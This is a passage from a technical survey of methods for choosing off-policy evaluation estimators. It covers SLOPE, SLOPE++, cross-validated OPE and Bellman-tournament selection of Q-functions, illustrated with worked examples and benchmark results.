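In both cases CNF(b) is at most (1 + 1/κ) times B(i*) + CNF(i*), and multiplying by 6 gives the theorem.

SLOPE doesn't use B, which appears only in the analysis, so the guarantee holds for every valid and monotone B at once, including ones the analyst could never compute. The smallest such B(i) is the largest true bias among the first i candidates. If an early candidate has a large bias, the guarantee therefore uses a bias bound at least that large for every later candidate.

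### A large constant and a good rate

In the example above, each CNF is half the previous one, so κ = 0.5 and the constant is 18. Even with the smallest CNF, 0.025, the bound on the error is at least 18 × 0.025 = 0.45, which gives almost no information about a value between 0 and 1.

In *Improved Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Tucker later removed the assumption about κ and tightened the bound. Comparing î directly with any other candidate m shows why SLOPE's original intervals don't need the assumption. If m ≤ î, the two intervals overlap, so the estimates differ by at most 4CNF(m), and V̂_î is within B(m) + 5CNF(m) of V.

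If m > î, the interval of candidate î+1 does not overlap the interval of some earlier candidate j, because intervals on a line share a point whenever every two of them overlap. The estimates of î+1 and j then differ by more than 2CNF(î+1) + 2CNF(j). Fluctuations account for at most half of this difference, so the two biases add up to more than CNF(j). Each bias is at most B(m), so CNF(î) ≤ CNF(j) < 2B(m), and the error of V̂_î is below 3B(m). In both cases, the error is at most 5(B(m) + CNF(m)).

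In the example, this lowers the smallest possible guarantee from 0.45 to 0.125. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (2022) gives Tucker's version of the rule, which accepts candidate m only if its estimate is within CNF(m) + (√6 − 1)CNF(j) of every earlier estimate V̂ⱼ. This tolerance is narrower than SLOPE's 2CNF(m) + 2CNF(j), so the search tends to stop earlier. The constant in its guarantee is √6 + 3, or about 5.4.

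These constants have less effect on how fast the error falls as the log grows. Su and colleagues derive the rate for actions between 0 and 1, such as prices, when the logging policy chooses uniformly. The estimator uses only the events whose logged action lies within a distance h of the target policy's action. If the reward changes by at most L per unit of action, the bias is at most Lh, while the fluctuation is of order 1/√(nh). An analyst who knew L could choose h to get an error of order (L log(1/δ)/n)^(1/3). SLOPE does not require L. It chooses among geometrically spaced values of h, with κ equal to the ratio between neighbouring values, and its error is of order (L log(log(n)/δ)/n)^(1/3). For a million events, log(log n) is only about 2.6.

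The theorem bounds the absolute error with high probability. A corollary converts this into a bound on the MSE, which Su and colleagues consider looser because a valid CNF usually has to be larger than the standard deviation.

### Ordering shrunken estimators by λ

The experiments in the SLOPE paper did not tune λ for shrunken weights, but *Policy Adaptive Estimator Selection*, a 2023 set of slides, lists SLOPE as one way to tune it for both clipping and optimistic shrinkage. Neither 2020 paper states the result below, which comes from checking SLOPE's conditions against the formulas in both papers.

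Both min(λ, w) and λw/(w² + λ) never rise as λ decreases. E[|ŵ − w|], which is a valid bound on the bias, therefore rises when the candidates are listed from the largest λ to the smallest. Proposition 1 of the shrinkage paper bounds the variance by (E[ŵ²] + 1)/n. This bound and the largest weight both fall along the list, so a CNF built from them, for example with Bernstein's inequality, falls too.

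It also doesn't fall too fast. Multiplying λ by a factor γ below 1 leaves each clipped weight at least γ times its former size, because min(γλ, w) ≥ γ·min(λ, w). The same holds for optimistic shrinkage, because replacing λ by γλ multiplies the numerator by γ and makes the denominator smaller. A geometric grid with ratio γ therefore satisfies the condition with κ = γ, and the shrinkage paper already used geometric grids.

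The argument applies to one shape and one predictor at a time, because λ does not order candidates that have different shapes or predictors. One can still sort all the candidates by CNF, but their bias does not necessarily rise in that order. *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) therefore treats the choice between classes of estimators as a separate problem, to solve after SLOPE has tuned each class.

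Suppose the candidate estimators for the two-article site use weights of 16, 8, 4 and 2 for B, followed by DM. Set CNF to twice each estimate's standard deviation, as Su and colleagues did in their SLOPE experiments. With 100 visits and every estimate at its average, the five estimates are 0.56, 0.52, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, and all the intervals contain 0.48. SLOPE therefore selects DM, whose MSE of 0.0064 is close to the best possible 0.0054 and far below the 0.029 from the assumption-free bound. No positive κ exists here because DM's CNF is zero, but the argument without κ still applies.

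With 10,000 visits, SLOPE rejects DM but accepts a weight of 2, which has a bias of 0.07 and an MSE of 0.0049, compared with an MSE of 0.0003 for DR. The rule with the assumption-free bound would choose almost exactly DR. Tucker's narrower tolerance raises SLOPE's chosen weight only to 4. SLOPE's intervals extend four standard deviations to each side, so it keeps DM until DM's bias of 0.08 exceeds four standard deviations of DR. That takes about 8,000 visits, although DR is already more accurate than DM after 500.

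## How well data-driven selection has worked in tests

On the two-article site, SLOPE did well with 100 visits and badly with 10,000. Su and colleagues tested SLOPE on simulated problems with continuous actions and on simulated multi-step reinforcement learning problems. They set the confidence width (CNF) to two standard deviations, which is usually narrower than the bounds in their theorems but strictly valid only for large logs.

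### Bandwidths for continuous actions

The first tests used the estimator for prices and other continuous actions, which keeps only logged events whose actions are within a distance h, called the bandwidth, of the target policy's action. SLOPE chose h from seven values between 1/2 and 1/128. The simulations varied the policies, the shape and steepness of the reward, the weighting of nearby events, and the size of the log, from 10 to 100,000 events. The paper's text gives 1,000 conditions, which matches the product of the settings it lists, but the caption of the results figure gives 480. Each condition had 30 simulated logs.

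In aggregate, SLOPE beat every fixed bandwidth. In one condition, it could choose only between bandwidths of 1/4 and 1/32, and it chose 1/4 for small logs and switched to 1/32 as the log grew.

Beating fixed bandwidths was fairly easy in this experiment, because no single bandwidth could do well across all the conditions. According to a formula in the paper's proof, the best bandwidth h is proportional to L^(−2/3) n^(−1/3), where L is the steepness of the reward and n is the log size. L ranged from 0.1 to 10, which changes the best h by a factor of about 22, and the range of log sizes changes it by another factor of about 22. Su and colleagues didn't compare SLOPE with another selection rule, because the one they knew of was too slow to run on so many conditions. The experiment therefore supports adapting the bandwidth to the data, but doesn't show that SLOPE adapts it better than another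 rule would.

The theory is more informative on this point, because SLOPE's n^(−1/3) error rate nearly matches what an analyst who knew L could achieve. At this rate, halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary average. If the logging policy isn't uniform and its density can fall to 0.1 for some actions, the guarantee is the same as for a uniform policy with a tenth as much data.

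### How many steps to weight

In reinforcement learning, actions come in sequence and affect what happens next. The log holds n trajectories of H steps each, and a policy's value is the expected sum of rewards, with the reward at step h discounted by γ^(h−1). The importance weight at step h, ρₕ, is the product of the weights of the first h actions. If the target policy is twice as likely as the logging policy to take each logged action, the weight after ten steps is 1,024.

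The alternative is a fitted model that predicts the future reward from any state. It has low variance but is often biased. Thomas and Brunskill proposed a compromise in 2016, which weights the first η steps and lets the model predict the rest:

V̂_η = average over trajectories of [ Σ γ^(h−1) ρₕ rₕ for h = 1 to η, plus γ^η ρ_η M(x_{η+1}) ]

Here M is the model's prediction from the state reached after η steps. Setting η = 0 uses the model alone, and setting η = H applies importance weights to the whole trajectory. SLOPE goes through the candidates from η = H down to 0, so variance should fall and bias should rise along the way.

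The main competitor was MAGIC, also by Thomas and Brunskill. It mixes the estimates for different η rather than picking one, in proportions that minimise an approximation of the MSE. Su and colleagues note that this approximation is too low. The other two competitors were the model alone and a self-normalised doubly robust estimator that weights full trajectories. The tests covered 106 conditions in four simulated environments, with 128 to 1,024 trajectories per log and 100 logs per condition.

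SLOPE was significantly better than MAGIC in 25% of the conditions and significantly worse in 16%, with no significant difference in the other 59%. This is only a moderate lead, although Su and colleagues describe SLOPE as dominating the other methods. MAGIC did slightly better overall than the model alone, and the doubly robust estimator did worst, mainly because of its variance.

SLOPE's clearest success was on Hybrid, a 22-step task. The model doesn't distinguish between states in the first two steps but is almost perfect afterwards, so the best choice is η = 2. Given the two policies' action probabilities, the importance weight can reach about 54 after two steps and about 1.1 million after all 22. With 500 trajectories, SLOPE chose η = 2 in 90% of the replicates. It matched or beat the other methods at every log size, from 10 to 50,000 trajectories.

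This task suits SLOPE unusually well because the estimates stay almost unbiased as η falls from 22 to 2, while their variance drops sharply. Below 2, the model's early errors enter the estimates. On the two-article site, by contrast, the bias grew gradually from one candidate to the next.

### Candidates without a clear order

In 2021, Tucker and Jonathan Lee removed the assumption that CNF must not fall too abruptly from one candidate to the next. The change matters in reinforcement learning, where weighting one more step can multiply CNF several times over. On the Hybrid task, the constant would be about 56 in the original guarantee and 5.4 in the revised one. The revised procedure, SLOPE++, also gave better results on a contextual bandit task.

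SLOPE++ still requires the bias to rise as CNF falls, which an analyst can't check from the log. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* uses SLOPE++ to choose which features of an action to use when computing weights, and it is unclear whether the requirement holds there. Using more features should reduce the bias, but it isn't obvious which of two different sets of the same size would have less bias.

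The ordering can also be doubtful when there is only one setting to tune. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Slate Bandit Policies via Optimizing Abstraction* (2024) evaluates ranked lists by grouping them and weighting the groups. A setting, β, controls how much detail the groups keep. SLOPE often selected a β whose error was close to that of the best β. For β between 1 and 10, higher values reduced variance and increased bias, as SLOPE requires. At lower values the results were unstable, although the theory predicts the same trade-off there.

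Two later methods don't need an ordering. PAS-IF, from 2023, trains a neural network to split the log into two parts, as if two different policies had collected them, so that the weights between these artificial policies resemble the real ones. It then selects the estimator that best predicts the average reward in one part from the data in the other. AutoOPE, from 2024, trains a model on many artificial evaluation problems with known answers to predict which estimator will do best on a new problem. Its success depends on how closely the new problem resembles the artificial ones.

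### Cross-validation with an unbiased judge

The SLOPE paper rules out cross-validation, on the grounds that "there is no unbiased and low variance approach to compare estimators". Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025), in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, dispute this. They point out that individual labels in supervised learning are noisy too, and that cross-validation works there because it averages over many of them. Their method has four steps:

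1. Split the log at random into a training part and a validation part.
2. Compute the candidate's estimate from the training part, and an unbiased estimate, by IPS or DR, from the validation part. The unbiased estimator is the validator.
3. Record the squared difference between the two, and repeat for several random splits (ten in the main experiments).
4. Average the squared differences, add their standard deviation, and select the candidate with the lowest total. The final estimate uses the whole log.

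Even a very noisy validator can preserve the comparison between candidates on average. Suppose the two-article site has 100 visits and uses 50 of them to compute DM and DR, and the other 50 to compute DR again as the validator. On 50 visits, DM has an MSE of 0.0064 and DR has an MSE of 0.0640. The validator's variance is also 0.0640. Because its noise is independent of both candidates, it adds 0.0640 to each expected squared difference, giving 0.0704 for DM and 0.1280 for DR, so the gap between them still equals the gap between their MSEs.

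Cief and colleagues divide the log in proportion to the variances of the candidate and the validator, rather than in half, so the noisier of the two gets more data. For estimators that average over events, the expected squared difference between their estimates is then the candidate's squared bias, plus twice its variance on the full log, plus twice the validator's. The validator's term is again the same for every candidate, but the candidate's own variance counts double, which tilts the choice somewhat towards low-variance estimators.

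But an analyst has only one log. Suppose the site shows B five times and gets five clicks, as happens in about 8% of logs with five showings of B. If A's clicks are at their average, DR returns 0.88 on the whole log, and averaging the validator over more splits brings its average closer to 0.88. If each split divides the log in half, the average squared difference approaches 0.19 for DM and 0.12 for DR. The method would select DR, which is off by 0.32, over DM, which is off by 0.08. The shrinkage paper's direct estimate of bias has the same weakness.

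Cief and colleagues' bound on the selected estimate includes this error as the squared distance between the validator's average over splits and the true value, which they call "out of our control". This distance shrinks with a larger log but not with more splits. They also found diminishing returns from additional splits, which they attribute to correlation between the splits.

The validator must also be unbiased. When Cief and colleagues used DM as the validator, the method selected DM even where DM performed poorly.

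### Tests on nine datasets

The first experiment compared methods for choosing among IPS, DM and DR on nine classification datasets turned into bandit problems, with 500 runs per dataset. The target policy favoured the same kind of actions as the logging policy, but more strongly. Cross-validation with DR as the validator was significantly better than every other method on two datasets and never much worse on the rest. SLOPE also did well, which Cief and colleagues attribute to its assumptions holding in this setting. PAS-IF tended to select DM even though DM was inaccurate.

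In a second experiment, the target policy favoured the actions that looked worst. DR was no longer the best candidate, but cross-validation still did well, even with DR as the validator. SLOPE did worse. IPS and DR are both unbiased, so their intervals usually overlapped, and SLOPE moved from IPS to DR whether or not DR was more accurate.

Part of this failure comes from how the experimenters set up SLOPE. They fixed the order as IPS, DR, DM, assuming that DR generally has lower variance than IPS. But when the target policy mostly picks wrong labels, nearly all the relevant rewards are zero, so IPS has little variance, while DR still multiplies the predictor's errors by large weights. The assumed order was therefore probably wrong on some datasets. Sorting the candidates by their estimated variance in each log, as SLOPE's theory requires, might have avoided the problem.

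Cief and colleagues also tried standard ten-fold cross-validation, which validates on a tenth of the log at a time and selects the estimator with the lowest average error. It did not work well either. On the two-article site, there is about a 60% chance that a tenth of 100 visits would include no showing of B. Adding the standard deviation to the average improved the results a lot, and splitting the log according to variance improved them even more.

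The 2020 claim was therefore too strong about cross-validation in general, but its reasoning was partly right. The available validators are unbiased but don't have low variance, and cross-validation needed changes to handle that variance before it became reliable.

The third experiment is the most relevant to the shrinkage paper because it tuned DRos and DRps, along with five other estimators, including SWITCH, clipped IPS and the harmonic correction. It covered 90 conditions, which combined the nine datasets with two target policies and five logging policies. When an estimator's inventors had supplied a theory-based tuning rule, that rule generally gave the lowest error. For DRos and DRps, the rule was a version of the shrinkage paper's selection rule. Cross-validation often matched the theory-based rules and typically beat SLOPE and PAS-IF.

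This is some evidence that the older of the two 2020 approaches chooses λ better than SLOPE does. It isn't decisive, because each condition had only five repetitions and the results average the MSE over all conditions, so a few conditions with very large errors could determine the ranking. The ordering SLOPE relies on holds for DRos and DRps, so a wrong order can't explain its weaker results there. Wide intervals, which made it shrink too much on the two-article site, might explain them.

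Cief and colleagues also tested choosing the estimator and its setting together. They could not use SLOPE for this because the combined list had no clear order. Both versions of cross-validation had an MSE about a tenth of PAS-IF's. The comparison may understate PAS-IF's performance, since Cief and colleagues had to modify its network and training to make it stable on their datasets. In the first experiment, PAS-IF took about 14 seconds per evaluation, compared with 0.13 seconds for cross-validation with DR and 0.005 seconds for SLOPE.

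### Selecting value functions in reinforcement learning

Recent work on selection in reinforcement learning has concentrated on choosing among fitted Q-functions, whereas SLOPE chooses among estimates of a single number, the policy's value. A Q-function gives the expected discounted reward from taking each action in each state and following the target policy afterwards. Averaging it over the starting states and actions gives the policy's value. A fitted Q-function could also serve as the model M in the estimator that SLOPE tunes.

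A correct Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation: its value now equals the expected reward plus γ times its average value at the next step. Choosing the candidate with the smallest squared one-step error on held-out data can favour a wrong one. Suppose a process starts in one state and moves with equal probability to a good state, which pays 1, or a bad state, which pays 0, and then ends. Ignoring discounting, the correct values are 0.5, 1 and 0. The correct function has a squared error of 0.25 at the first step, because the next state is random, and none at the second. A wrong function with values 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 has a squared error of 0.0625 at each step, so its total is lower, at 0.125.

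LSTD-Tournament, which Pai Liu, Nan Jiang and others presented at NeurIPS in 2025, multiplies each candidate's one-step error by another candidate's value, or by its own, instead of squaring it, and averages the products over the held-out data. For the correct function, this average is zero in expectation whatever the multiplier. In the example, the wrong function's errors at the second step are −0.25 in the good state and +0.25 in the bad one. Multiplying them by the correct values, 1 and 0, gives a nonzero average, which reveals the mistake. The method finds each candidate's largest average, in absolute value, across all the multipliers and selects the candidate for which it is smallest.

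Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) point out in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* that the guarantee for LSTD-Tournament weakens when candidates are nearly proportional to one another. This is common when the candidates come from similar settings of one algorithm. Their alternative, pairwise Bellman validation (PBV), uses the difference between two candidates as the multiplier. If one of the two is correct, the difference is exactly the other's error. Usually no candidate is exactly correct, so PBV also subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the difference, which stops a very poor candidate from distorting the scores of good ones.

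PBV's guarantee needs a condition on how the logged data relate to the target policy, and this condition can fail when the target policy differs greatly from the one that logged the data. An importance-weighted version removes the condition, but must first estimate how much more often the target policy would visit each state and action than the logging policy did. The table gives the mean absolute error of the policy's estimated value after selection, with the number of test cases in brackets. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and DeepOPE covers four simulated robots.

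| Selection rule | Hopper, main (60) | Hopper, poor coverage (60) | Hopper, model-based (36) | DeepOPE (220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 1.25 | 0.599 |
| Importance-weighted PBV | 2.31 | 5.25 | 1.61 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 1.89 | 0.587 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 1.36 | 0.597 |
| Squared one-step error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 2.56 | 0.733 |

PBV beat both versions of LSTD-Tournament in all three Hopper groups, and every rule beat the squared one-step error. Importance weighting helped mainly in separate tests where van der Laan and colleagues ensured that part of the log came from the target policy. These results don't rank the new methods against SLOPE, which was not included because Q-functions from different networks have no natural order of bias.

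On DeepOPE, the four newer rules performed almost equally well. Errors there are expressed as a fraction of the gap between the lowest and highest policy values in each environment, so an error of 0.6 is more than half that gap. Either most of the 60 candidates in each case were poor, or none of the rules could reliably find the good ones.
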